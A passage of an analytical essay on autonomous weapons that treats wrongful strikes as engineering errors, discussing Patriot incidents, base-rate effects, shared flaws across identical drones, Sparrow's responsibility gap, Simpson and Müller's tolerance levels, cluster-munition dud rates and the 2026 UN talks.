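| Flight 752, 2020 | Crew misaligned the radar, and the operator fired without permission | Systematic failure in operation, on Iran's account | An alignment check that blocks firing, and closed airspace |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Drone hit a wall on its way to a gas station | Probably functional insufficiency | For the crash, better obstacle avoidance. For civilian deaths at gas stations, a different choice of target |

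The row for flight 752 is the most disputed, because Iran controlled the evidence and an Ontario court rejected the idea that the launch was a mistake. In the Zaporizhzhia case, there is little doubt that the drone killed three people, but the evidence that it was autonomous comes mainly from Ukrainian officials, and nobody has shown publicly why it hit the wall.

Investigators agreed on most of the facts about the Tornado but disagreed about which cause to emphasise. US Central Command stressed the aircraft's transponder, while the British summary and the Defense Science Board gave more weight to the Patriot system and the way the Army used it. No one now seriously disputes that flight 655 was climbing, but there is still disagreement about how much of the confusion came from the sailors and how much from the equipment. The Lohatlha row depends on a short official explanation that outsiders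 have not been able to check in detail.

Most of the cases fall into more than one class because the classes describe causes, and an accident usually has several. The Tornado's transponder, the Patriot's criteria and the crew's missing equipment were all necessary, or nearly so, for the missile to hit. An investigator who stopped at the transponder would report a broken part, while one who went on to the criteria would report a bad specification. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by defining a fault as whatever someone judges the cause to be. However, that definition lets an organisation choose the class that embarrasses it least, and Central Command's account placed the fault in the British aircraft.

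It is therefore safer to classify each cause separately, and then ask which change would prevent the most accidents at a reasonable cost. Narrower criteria for identifying missiles protect every aircraft that flies near a Patriot, including those with broken transponders, whereas a new transponder protects one aircraft until it breaks. If the criteria are too narrow, however, the battery may miss a real missile.

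## Where the comparison between inspection machines and weapons breaks down

Narrowing the criteria by which a Patriot battery identifies missiles is a lot like resetting a jar sorter that throws away too much good glass. The idea that weapon errors are ordinary engineering errors rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. An autonomous weapon is a detector joined to an actuator.
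2. Engineers can specify and measure a detector's errors, and trace them to causes.
3. Errors in weapons have the same kinds of causes as errors in inspection machines.
4. Investigators should therefore classify a wrongful attack as an engineering fault, and engineers should correct it as one.

Describing an autonomous weapon as a detector joined to an actuator is largely accurate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, wants strict limits on these weapons but defines them in much the same way. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), they apply force when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. This definition also covers landmines.

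The causes of error match fairly well too, since factories also have broken pins, misaligned sensors and overly broad rules. The comparison breaks down mostly in the claim that engineers can specify and measure the errors, and in the step to the conclusion.

### What the argument gets right

Treating a machine's error as a design failure directs attention to things people can change. Engineers can act on the finding that a landing aircraft could meet the Patriot's criteria for a missile, whereas blaming the chaos of war gives an army nothing to repair. Treating errors this way also leads people to ask for numbers. A glassworks wouldn't buy a sorter just because the seller called it reliable, and an army has more reason to ask how often a weapon selects the wrong target, and in what conditions.

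People also misidentify targets. CNA (2018), a US defence research organisation, reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Heller (2023), a legal scholar, accuses critics of comparing autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately and reasons well. In a reply, Bo (2025) disputes the claim that these weapons will be far more accurate than people.

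CNA's figure can't settle that dispute because it doesn't provide a human error rate to compare with a machine's. It gives the share of casualties that came from misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentify the people they see. A machine's errors may be easier to correct, though, because an army can install a better program on every drone it owns but has to train soldiers one by one.

### What the sensor has to detect

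A chip is a physical defect in a jar, and it won't disappear between the camera and the air jet. Whether an attacker may target a person depends on what that person is doing and why. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps the legal protection of a civilian, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses it during the theft. The two thefts could look the same to a camera.

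Soldiers are also protected once they surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and their status can change within seconds. The ICRC doubts that a weapon could reliably distinguish a soldier who is laying down a rifle from one who is about to raise it. Governments don't even agree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as a surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

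Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that computers can't replace human judgement in close combat. Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. During a long firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. Ramos authorised the platoon to fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but wants a person to make the decision, because "AI computes; it does not judge". The story is good evidence that the task is hard, but weaker evidence that it should be left to people, since an experienced leader with plenty of information still got it wrong.

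Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons by arguing that the law requires less knowledge of people's intentions than critics suppose. Soldiers who want to surrender have to express it clearly, and their opponents needn't guess. Where fighters wear no uniform, a weapon can hold fire until someone points a gun at soldiers or civilians, which a camera can detect. Lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by phone may give no such sign, so a cautious program would treat them as civilians.

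In factory terms, Wood accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms, which deals with several of the hard cases. The weapon would ignore the thief at the military base, and it could treat every white flag as a surrender, regardless of which governments are right about what the flag means.

Wounded soldiers are harder to identify, because a man lying still might be unconscious or taking aim. Wood also points out that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot may lawfully fire at a wounded soldier whose condition would be obvious to someone in the same trench. The right decision about a target can therefore depend on what the attacker could reasonably know, whereas whether a jar is chipped doesn't depend on who inspects it.

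It is difficult to specify how reliably a program must recognise people who can no longer fight, because lawyers would first have to agree on who those people are. Engineers can require a program to detect 95 percent of rifles because a rifle is a physical object and they can check whether it was there.

The same problem arises with some objects. A tank is a military target by its nature, but the ICRC notes that a civilian truck borrowed by an army is a target only while it is being used to carry troops. A weapon that identifies the truck correctly may still attack it when the army is not using it.

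### Finding out what a weapon got wrong

A glassworks can estimate how many chips its sorter misses by having people examine 1,000 jars that passed, and it can find the false alarms in the reject bin. Both kinds of error are harder to check after a strike. The explosion may have destroyed the object that the program classified as a rifle, the dead can't explain what they were doing, and the fighters the weapon missed have moved on.

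If a weapon transmits its sensor data, engineers can replay the recording and see what score the program gave a blurred shape, but they may not be able to identify the shape either. If an army assumes that everyone its weapon killed was a fighter unless someone proves otherwise, the weapon will seem more accurate than it is.

Even investigators with good access can fail to find the cause. According to Scharre, the US Army still didn't know in 2016 why a Patriot missile had hit a US Navy fighter in 2003. The false missile track explained why the Patriot was launched but not why it hit the fighter. The missile's seeker may have locked on to the nearest aircraft.

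Armies can also measure errors before a war. They could send actors carrying rifles or mops past a drone and count how often it confuses the two. Measuring rare errors would take far more trials. Scharre cites the Defense Science Board's estimate that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion. To show with 95 percent confidence that a unit misidentifies fewer than one aircraft in a million, testers would need about three million trials without an error.

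### An enemy who changes the conditions

A military system has an enemy who wants it to fail. In a factory, the owner chooses the lamps, cameras and belt speed, and nobody tries to disguise the chipped jars. Scharre draws a similar contrast with nuclear power plants, where everyone involved is trying to keep the system safe. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and decoys among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime.

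An enemy can change a weapon's error rate after it has been measured. Suppose a drone misses 5 percent of tanks in trials because 5 percent of them are under a type of netting that prevents its program from recognizing them. If the enemy finds this out and puts the netting on every tank, the drone will miss nearly all of them. The trials measured the error rate correctly, but only for a mix of conditions that the enemy could change.

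Trained programs can also fail in ways people don't expect. Scharre describes an experiment in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune gave image-recognition programs pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The programs identified them as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence. The programs were good at recognising ordinary pictures, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

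### Holding fire as a safe state

When something goes wrong in a robot cell, the robot can usually protect people by stopping. A weapon can similarly hold fire, and for an attack drone this may work well. In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that a machine can wait for better evidence because the army loses only hardware if the enemy shoots it down. A soldier who fears being killed has a stronger reason to shoot first.

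A missile defence system doesn't have that option. If it holds fire and the threat is real, the missile may kill the people the system was meant to protect, as happened at Dhahran. Scharre reports that after a Patriot shot down the British Tornado in 2003, crews kept the system on standby to prevent automatic launches. Standby protected friendly aircraft only until a missile seemed to be coming, which is how the F/A-18 was lost.

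This makes it hard to find a weapon that closely resembles an inspection machine. Missile defence has clearer targets and more controlled surroundings, but holding fire can be deadly. An attack drone that hunts people can hold fire more safely, but its targets are much harder to recognise. A drone that guards a patrol also has targets that are hard to recognise, and the soldiers may die if it waits too long.

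Operators can't stop some weapons after launching them. Scharre warns, for example, that an army may be unable to recall a Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars.

### Harm when the machine works

A weapon that correctly identifies a soldier may kill him, whereas nobody gets hurt when the jar sorter correctly rejects a chipped jar. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) argues that a machine which kills when it works is much more dangerous in an accident than one which does harm only when it malfunctions. A weapon can cause a lethal accident by doing its normal job in the wrong place, without any further breakdown.

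People who use a weapon have to justify its successes as well as its errors. In an interview for *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro contrasts weapons with self-driving cars. Both can kill by mistake, but people who use a weapon intend to do harm, which "carries a special legal and moral burden". Asaro also fears that governments will blame malfunctions instead of taking responsibility for their decisions. Treating a machine's error as an engineering fault can make that easier if people take it to mean that only engineers have to answer for the error.

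Wood describes a case in which a commander expects the machine to make errors. An enemy command centre in a city has between five and ten civilians inside, including cleaners and secretaries. The commander could drop a bomb that would kill everyone in the building or send in an armed drone that recognises uniforms reliably but weapons less well. The drone sometimes mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, so the commander expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood argues that the law would normally require the commander to choose the drone, because it would kill fewer civilians.

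An engineer would call the confusion over mops a functional insufficiency and try to fix it. Whether shooting a cleaner also breaks the law depends partly on what counts as an attack. Wood holds that the commander attacks the command centre and the drone merely carries out a process, as an artillery shell does after firing. On this view, the cleaner's death is incidental to an attack on a military target. The ICRC holds that an attack occurs each time an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a person. On that view, the cleaner looks much more like the target of an unlawful attack. Better measurements of the drone's accuracy wouldn't resolve this disagreement.

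A weapon can also attack the wrong object because someone sent it to the wrong place. Wood notes that some anti-tank weapons detect targets by sounds or vibrations that heavy construction vehicles also produce. If a commander uses one near a building site and it attacks a construction vehicle, Wood counts this as a failure by the people who chose the weapon. The sensor may have contributed to the error, and engineers might reasonably improve it, but the main and quickest remedy is to choose a different weapon.

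### Ten fighters among a thousand people

Even where everyone agrees on who is a fighter, a detector that would be respectable in a factory can perform badly on a battlefield. Suppose 1,000 people live in a district and 10 of them are fighters. A drone's program looks at each person once. It correctly identifies 95 percent of fighters and wrongly identifies 1 percent of civilians as fighters. It therefore selects

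10 × 0.95 = 9.5 fighters and 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 civilians.

Slightly more than half of the people the weapon selects are civilians because few of the people it assesses are combatants, just as the reject bin holds many sound jars because few jars are defective.

The result changes a great deal with the circumstances:

| Situation | Fighters selected | Civilians selected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 fighters among 1,000 people, one look at each | 9.5 | 9.9 |
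| The same, with false identification cut to 0.1% | 9.5 | 1 |
| The same as the first row, but fighters hide their weapons and detection falls to 50% | 5 | 9.9 |
| The same as the first row, but with ten independent looks at each person | 10 | 95 |
| 900 fighters among 1,000 people, one look at each | 855 | 1 |

The row with ten looks is a worst case because it assumes that a civilian has an independent 1 percent chance of failing each look. In practice, the program would often repeat its earlier answer, so the number of civilians who fail would be between 10 and 95. But people pick up tools, change clothes and move into shadow, so a drone that stays overhead for hours has more chances to misidentify each of them.

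A glassworks could reduce the waste by having someone look through the reject bin before crushing the glass. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator does a similar check by reviewing each target before the attack. The check is much less useful if the operator has only the machine's information, as the crew that shot down the Tornado found.

### One flaw in every copy

The table gives averages, but errors that happen all at once can do more damage than the same number spread over time. Scharre's main concern is that identical weapons share their flaws. Soldiers make mistakes too, but people often respond differently to the same situation, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake together.

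Suppose an army has 100 human crews, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of attacking the wrong target on any given day. The army would average one such attack a day. The chance of ten or more on the same day is less than one in ten million.

Now suppose the army has 100 identical drones with a flaw that appears only in a certain kind of light, which occurs on one day in 100. The average is still one wrongful attack a day, but all 100 happen on the same day. The army also has a better than even chance of seeing no errors for the first two months, and may decide in that time to buy more drones.

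Real crews aren't fully independent, since they share training and often watch the same kind of screen. Scharre himself quotes an Army investigation that criticised Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question". When people approve whatever the computer suggests, their differences provide much less protection.

Factories have identical machines too, so this is partly a difference of scale. But a strike cannot be undone, whereas a glassworks that discovers a flaw in its sorters can stop the belts and recall the jars.

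Scharre illustrates how much the possible damage can vary by comparing the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars:

| Weapon | Time in the air | What the operator chooses | Most wrong targets per weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | About 4.5 minutes | A particular known or likely radar | 1 |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | An area to search | 1 |
| Hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles | 8 to 24 hours | An area to search | As many as it has missiles |

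The HARM, the Harpy and the hypothetical drone could all use the same sensor and the same program. A HARM operator can check whether the target radar is in a city, while a Harpy operator can judge only the general area. If the program mistook civilian radars for military ones, the error would be the same in all three weapons, but the drone could do far more damage before anyone noticed.

### Narrow uses and stricter limits

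Defenders of the comparison can reply that many existing weapons work in conditions more like a factory's. A ship's automatic gun detects fast objects coming towards the ship, often over open sea, while a sailor supervises. The ICRC reports that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and almost all have a human supervisor.

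Some critics accept part of this reply. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse a sensor. So the argument is mostly about weapons that target people in crowded places on land.

Wood goes too far in saying that missile defences target objects that can "by definition, only be hostile". An incoming missile is hostile, but the object that a computer classifies as a missile may be a Tornado jet coming in to land. Limiting a system to a narrow use reduces such errors only if there is little else nearby for it to misclassify, and many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq in 2003.

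Limits on use can restore some of a factory's advantages. The ICRC wants a treaty that would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, and calls for limits on where they operate, for how long, and how many strikes they can make. In the example of the 1,000 people, a limit on location could move the drone from the district with 10 fighters to a position with 900. A time limit would reduce the number of looks and help operators predict what the weapon will encounter, which is easier over 20 minutes than over 20 hours. A limit on strikes would cap the damage from a shared flaw.

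These limits work mainly through decisions people make before launch. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that with responsible design and control measures, these weapons can improve compliance with the laws of war, and that a ban would be counterproductive.

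But armed forces may not keep to narrow uses. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, warns that they are using modern AI in a wider range of operations than they did earlier, more bounded systems. No treaty prevents this. In November 2026, a review conference of the UN weapons convention failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, a failure that ICRC (2026) regretted. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

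The case for treating people separately is strong, because limiting where and when a weapon operates doesn't make people easier to classify. If a trench contains only soldiers, the drone's 1 percent error on civilians hardly matters, but some of the soldiers will be wounded and others may be trying to surrender. Wood accepts that a weapon must either be able to recognise such people or operate in a way that spares them, and suggests one that strikes only once. It couldn't attack again and kill the people it had just wounded, though it might still hit someone another weapon had already wounded.

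## How much error is acceptable, and who is to blame for it

Even weapons that strike only once, in places with few civilians, will sometimes kill the wrong person. Anyone who wants to permit such weapons has to say how often such errors are acceptable and who should be held responsible for the deaths that still occur.

### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some of these deaths. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when there is no pilot.

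The designers built the aircraft to learn from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do. The commander sent it on the mission but did not choose the column as its target, and Sparrow thinks blaming the commander would be like blaming an officer for a soldier who disobeyed orders. The remaining candidate is the machine, but punishment makes sense only for something that can suffer. A machine that could suffer would probably matter morally in its own right, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would bring no moral gain. Sparrow holds that the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings. He concludes that armies should not use weapons that will regularly kill without anyone being responsible.

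Sparrow's argument concerns machines that act for something like reasons of their own but lack the competence to take the blame, and he compares them to child soldiers. A Patriot battery is different because people set its goals in advance, so the argument has less force against existing weapons than against the ones he imagined.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that the comparison with child soldiers works against him. They accept that a child can sometimes do something terrible for which nobody is fully responsible. But when Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, Kony was responsible for the killings they committed. The same holds when the task is legitimate. Someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is negligent, and the learner's partial competence is no excuse. An army that sends out a partially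 competent machine is negligent in the same way.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, reaches a similar conclusion from the principle that commanders answer for how their troops use violence. He discusses Steven Green, an American soldier who took part in the rape and murder of an Iraqi girl and killed her family. Green had earlier written on a screening form that he had no interests except killing Iraqis, but his leaders kept him on duty. Schieman argues that Green's guilt did not reduce theirs. In his view, an autonomous weapon is a tool, so all the blame falls on the people who build, approve and deploy it.

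These replies work well when sending the machine was careless, but less well when it was reasonable. Suppose an army tests a weapon thoroughly, finds that it makes very few mistakes, and uses it as the manual directs. If the weapon then kills a civilian, nobody has been negligent, and Sparrow could ask again who is responsible.

### The bridge and the drug

Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in such a case, but deny that this makes the weapon wrong to use. They start with the example of a bridge, whose specification might require it to last 100 years, carry vehicles of up to 5 tons, and survive temperatures from −20 to +50°C and an earthquake of magnitude 5. They call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. Whoever sets it has to weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against the bridge's value and the harm a collapse would do, and consider who would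 suffer that harm.

If the bridge collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and the official who inspected it probably is too. If the engineer met the legal standard without any way of knowing it was too low, the responsibility is public. But if a once-in-300-years rain carries away the piers, it may be nobody's fault, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

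That last category is bigger than it sounds, because a bridge has about a 28 percent chance of meeting a once-in-300-years rainfall over 100 years. The people who approved the bridge could have worked this out, so if it collapses they have to argue that the risk was worth taking, rather than that the collapse was unforeseeable.

For some products, one failure doesn't show whether the product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller use the example of the malaria drug mefloquine, which makes some patients hallucinate. Suppose no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate. If one man does, his doctor can't tell from his case whether the drug meets that requirement. Someone has to count how many patients hallucinate in a large group. Regulators therefore test and license the drug as a type, whereas they inspect each large bridge individually.

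The company that sells mefloquine may still owe the man compensation, since it knowingly sold something that could harm him. Simpson and Müller call the company responsible but not blameworthy, because it did everything morality required. For weapons, they divide the blame in much the same way:

| What went wrong | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The government did not regulate the weapon | Public authorities |
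| The weapon is less reliable than required because of how engineers designed or built it | Engineers |
| Soldiers used it outside the conditions set for it | The soldiers and commanders who did so |
| Everyone met the requirements, and it still killed a civilian | Nobody |

To illustrate the last row, Simpson and Müller imagine a permitted rate of one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants. They describe these deaths as "outside" the tolerance level, meaning beyond what anyone had a duty to prevent. This can confuse engineers, who would say that a machine whose error rate is permitted is within tolerance.

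They borrow the philosopher Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it, rather than claiming that the dead civilian had no right to live. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right not to be killed, but violates it only if diverting the trolley was wrong. So whether the civilian's right was violated depends on whether exposing civilians to the risk was wrong.

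### Sharing out the risk

A civilian could object that nobody asked for her consent, that she gains nothing from the weapon, and that the army has made its own soldiers safer by moving the danger onto her. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously. If it succeeds, the tolerance level has to be strict, which means someone is to blame for every civilian the weapon kills. They compare this case to an early age of motoring in which only the Toads of *The Wind in the Willows* own cars and the other animals walk. In that world, someone is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian.

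To answer the objection, they adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die if nobody acts. A government could change the risks in several ways:

| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
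| G | None for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes the risk five times higher for a million people to protect the rest. Lenman argues that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person affected and must be able to justify the risk to each of them, and nobody could justify policy F to the million people whose risk it raises.

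Policy G is also unequal, but nobody is worse off than before. Half the population faces no risk, and the risk to the other half falls by half. Policy H would be fairer with the same number of deaths, and Simpson and Müller say a government should choose it if it can. They think armies can't, because a robot takes its own side's soldiers out of danger but can't do the same for civilians near the fighting.

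They argue that autonomous weapons can resemble policy G. The civilian's risk from these weapons should be compared with the danger she would face from an army of human soldiers, not with the safety of peacetime. If the weapons reduce that danger, she benefits from them, just as villagers in a flood-prone valley benefit from a dam that might burst but is less dangerous than the undammed river.

A weapon therefore has to meet two conditions. Civilians must face less risk of wrongful death than they would from all-human forces, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. The first condition is more demanding than some military ethicists would accept, because it forbids an army to protect its own soldiers by putting enemy civilians in more danger. Simpson and Müller expect some weapons to meet both conditions, such as machines that attack only armoured vehicles and artillery in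 a border zone.

The first condition also concerns the total risk to civilians, which an error rate per strike doesn't measure. Suppose human crews make 100 strikes a month and hit the wrong target in 10 percent of them. Drones replace them and hit the wrong target in 2 percent of strikes, but they are so cheap that the army makes 1,000 strikes a month. The number of strikes on wrong targets rises from 10 to 20 a month. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise an error rate one-fifth that of human crews, but the drones would still fail the first condition.

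### Horror and respect

Simpson and Müller consider two objections that don't depend on the number of deaths. One is that being hunted by a machine is distinctively horrifying. Many people might prefer a higher risk of being killed by a human to a lower risk of being killed by a machine, much as some shoppers would pay a higher price to avoid a tax. The other objection, from Sparrow and the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that even killing in war must show some respect for the victim as a person, and delegating it to a machine doesn't.

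Their answer to both is that people will get used to robots, because what counts as an insult depends partly on convention, which changes. Shoppers disliked self-checkout machines at first and then accepted them. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and few now think this is more disrespectful than killing with a bayonet.

This is the weakest part of their case. Shoppers can choose another till, and the people who get used to a weapon may not be its targets. Familiarity doesn't always bring acceptance either. Armies had used landmines for generations before most governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the horror alone can't justify a ban that would lead to many more deaths. A civilian might reasonably hate the idea of a robot killing her family and still prefer the weapon less likely to kill them.

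Simpson and Müller don't claim that their two conditions are enough to make a weapon permissible. They concede, for example, that a country with such weapons may go to war too readily. They want governments to regulate these weapons rather than ban them.

### The missing human benchmark

Nobody can check the first condition without knowing how much danger human soldiers pose, and Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. CNA's figure on misidentification in Afghanistan is no substitute, because it isn't an error rate.

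It is also unclear which humans should set the benchmark. If an army has badly trained soldiers and loose rules for opening fire, its weapons would have an easy standard to beat. The second condition helps here, since a weapon only slightly better than careless soldiers is probably not as safe as engineers could make it.

Armies could measure part of what is missing by showing the same recorded scenes to human crews and to the weapon's program, and counting the errors of each. Crews in a simulator aren't tired or afraid, so they would probably make fewer errors than in combat, but this benchmark would still be better than none.

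Bo's deeper objection to comparing humans with machines is that armies are combining them. She cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. According to one source, officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. A wrongful strike under such a system is partly a human error and partly the machine's. This doesn't refute the first condition, which compares whole forces with and without the weapon, but it makes blame harder to divide. The engineer can point to the officer who approved the strike, and the officer can point to the program. Schieman answers that blame isn't a fixed quantity, so two people can each deserve a great deal of it.

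Bo says states also have no agreement or clear understanding about how much error to tolerate. She asks whether a weapon would be indiscriminate by its nature at an error rate of 50 percent, or only at 70 percent. To answer, governments would first have to agree on which error rate they meant. In the earlier example of the district with 10 fighters, the drone's maker could correctly report an error rate of 1 percent, the share of civilians the drone misidentified, while its critics could correctly report 51 percent, the share of civilians among the people it selected.

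A number can be defensible even when people disagree about it. Countries have different speed limits, and few people conclude that there should be none, but a driver who breaks a speed limit can find out what it was.

### Who gains from a lenient level

An official who inspects a bridge serves most of the people who will drive over it. A weapon's regulator works for the country that will use the weapon, while the civilians at risk usually live elsewhere and can't vote for anyone who sets the tolerance level. The factory that chose its own threshold had a similar conflict of interest, but its customers could stop buying its jars.

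Armies have some reasons to want accuracy. Strikes on the wrong people waste ammunition, kill friendly troops and turn the population against the army. These reasons are strongest for errors that harm the army itself. An army that loses soldiers whenever its weapon misses an enemy, but suffers little when the weapon kills a farmer, will be tempted to lower the threshold for attack.

The second condition leaves room for that temptation, because people disagree about what is feasible. Simpson and Müller let the bridge builder refuse an expensive improvement if the money would do more good elsewhere. For weapons they require the lowest risk that technology allows, but they explain this as a duty to take "reasonable precautions". A ministry could argue that a sensor costing ten times as much isn't reasonable. They want international organisations to hold badly governed states to account, but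 expect well-governed states to mostly regulate themselves.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

An average can also conceal a policy F. Suppose a million civilians live in a war zone, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrongly killed by human soldiers, which means 100 expected deaths. An army replaces the soldiers with drones that halve the risk for 900,000 people. The other 100,000 are farmers who carry long tools, and the drones' program often takes these for rifles, so the farmers' risk doubles to 1 in 5,000. The expected deaths are

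900,000 ÷ 20,000 + 100,000 ÷ 5,000 = 45 + 20 = 65.

Civilians as a whole are safer, but nobody could justify the change to the farmers. Human soldiers also mistake tools for rifles, but some will look twice, whereas every drone runs the same program. Bo mentions a similar pattern in facial recognition, which works better on men and on people with lighter skin.

Simpson and Müller can accept this criticism without giving up their account, because their reasoning requires a justification to each person. But a single average is then not enough. A regulator would need a separate limit for each group the weapon might endanger, like the separate limits for clear and green glass, and it would be difficult to identify those groups in advance.

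Repetition also affects blame. The first farmer's death may be nobody's fault if thorough testing gave no sign of the problem. Once the army knows that its drones confuse hoes with rifles, it can foresee the next death, and a commander who keeps sending the drones over farmland is to blame for it. Deaths that are nobody's fault should therefore become rarer if the army investigates them. An army that avoids investigating shouldn't be excused because it didn't know about the problem.

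### Dud rates and the ban on cluster munitions

Governments wrote a tolerance for error into the law of war in 1996, when they revised Protocol II of the CCW, which covers landmines. Its technical annex limits failures in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10 percent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

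That is very close to what Simpson and Müller propose, since it regulates a type of weapon by its failure rate and accepts that a few mines will outlast the limit. But the protocol set up no independent body to test whether mines met the standard.

Cluster munitions show why test conditions matter. These are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter many small explosives called submunitions, some of which fail to go off and can explode later if disturbed. The Israeli-made M85 submunition had a fuse meant to destroy it if it didn't explode on impact. Its supporters claimed a dud rate below 1 percent, but after Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, clearance experts put the rate at between 5 and 10 percent. Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern argued in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007) that trials had not reproduced the conditions of combat.

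Each dud is a malfunction, because the submunition was supposed to explode and didn't. But an army that fires thousands of submunitions can predict roughly how many duds it will leave. Replacing them with an identical batch would leave about as many, so the dud rate is a property of the design. Although nobody chooses which child will pick up a dud, the people who choose the weapon also choose roughly how many duds are left on the ground.

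More than 100 governments took this view in 2008, when they adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions. During the negotiations, some had wanted to exempt submunitions that destroyed themselves or had a dud rate below 1 percent. The final treaty has no exemption based on a measured dud rate. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, but only if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms for destroying and deactivating itself. Inspectors can check those features by examining the weapon, without relying on a manufacturer's trials. The exemption even permits some submunitions that find their own targets with sensors.

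A defender of the tolerance-level account could say that the ban supports it. The M85 failed the second condition because it left more duds than its users had claimed and armies had other shells that left fewer. That seems right, but governments learned the true rate only after civilians had been living among the duds. They were able to learn it because duds stay where they fall and clearance teams can count them, and an autonomous weapon's mistakes would be much harder to count.

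The ban has lost some ground since then. The United States never joined. In 2008 it adopted its own 1 percent limit on dud rates, to take full effect after 2018, but dropped it in 2017. When it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, it said their dud rate was no higher than 2.35 percent. On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention, arguing that it needed every available means of defence against Russia. That year Lithuania and four other European countries also gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines, which Simpson and Müller had cited as evidence that governments can agree to give up a weapon.

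Lithuania would probably use such weapons on its own soil, so its citizens would live with the duds. Its decision is therefore more like a government's decision about a bridge than an invading army's would be, though a child who finds a dud twenty years later will have had no say in it. The remaining members still meet, most recently in Laos in autumn 2026 (Fruet, 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). Laos is still clearing submunitions that American aircraft dropped in the 1960s and 1970s.

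### Who sets the level now

No treaty sets an error rate for autonomous weapons. The December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, would have states test these weapons, including in realistic simulations, so that people understand their limitations. It would prohibit using a weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It would also have states investigate incidents that may have broken the law. But it sets no required level of reliability and gives no method for measuring it. The section on testing says only that states "should" do these things, in addition to their legal obligations. *Box IV* (March 2026), a statement by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, recommended deleting the phrase about legal obligations and negotiating the text into a legally binding instrument.

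The group changed the text again before adopting it on 4 September 2026. It probably did not add a numerical limit then, because most of the changes made the text less strict. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress states had made, though it considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

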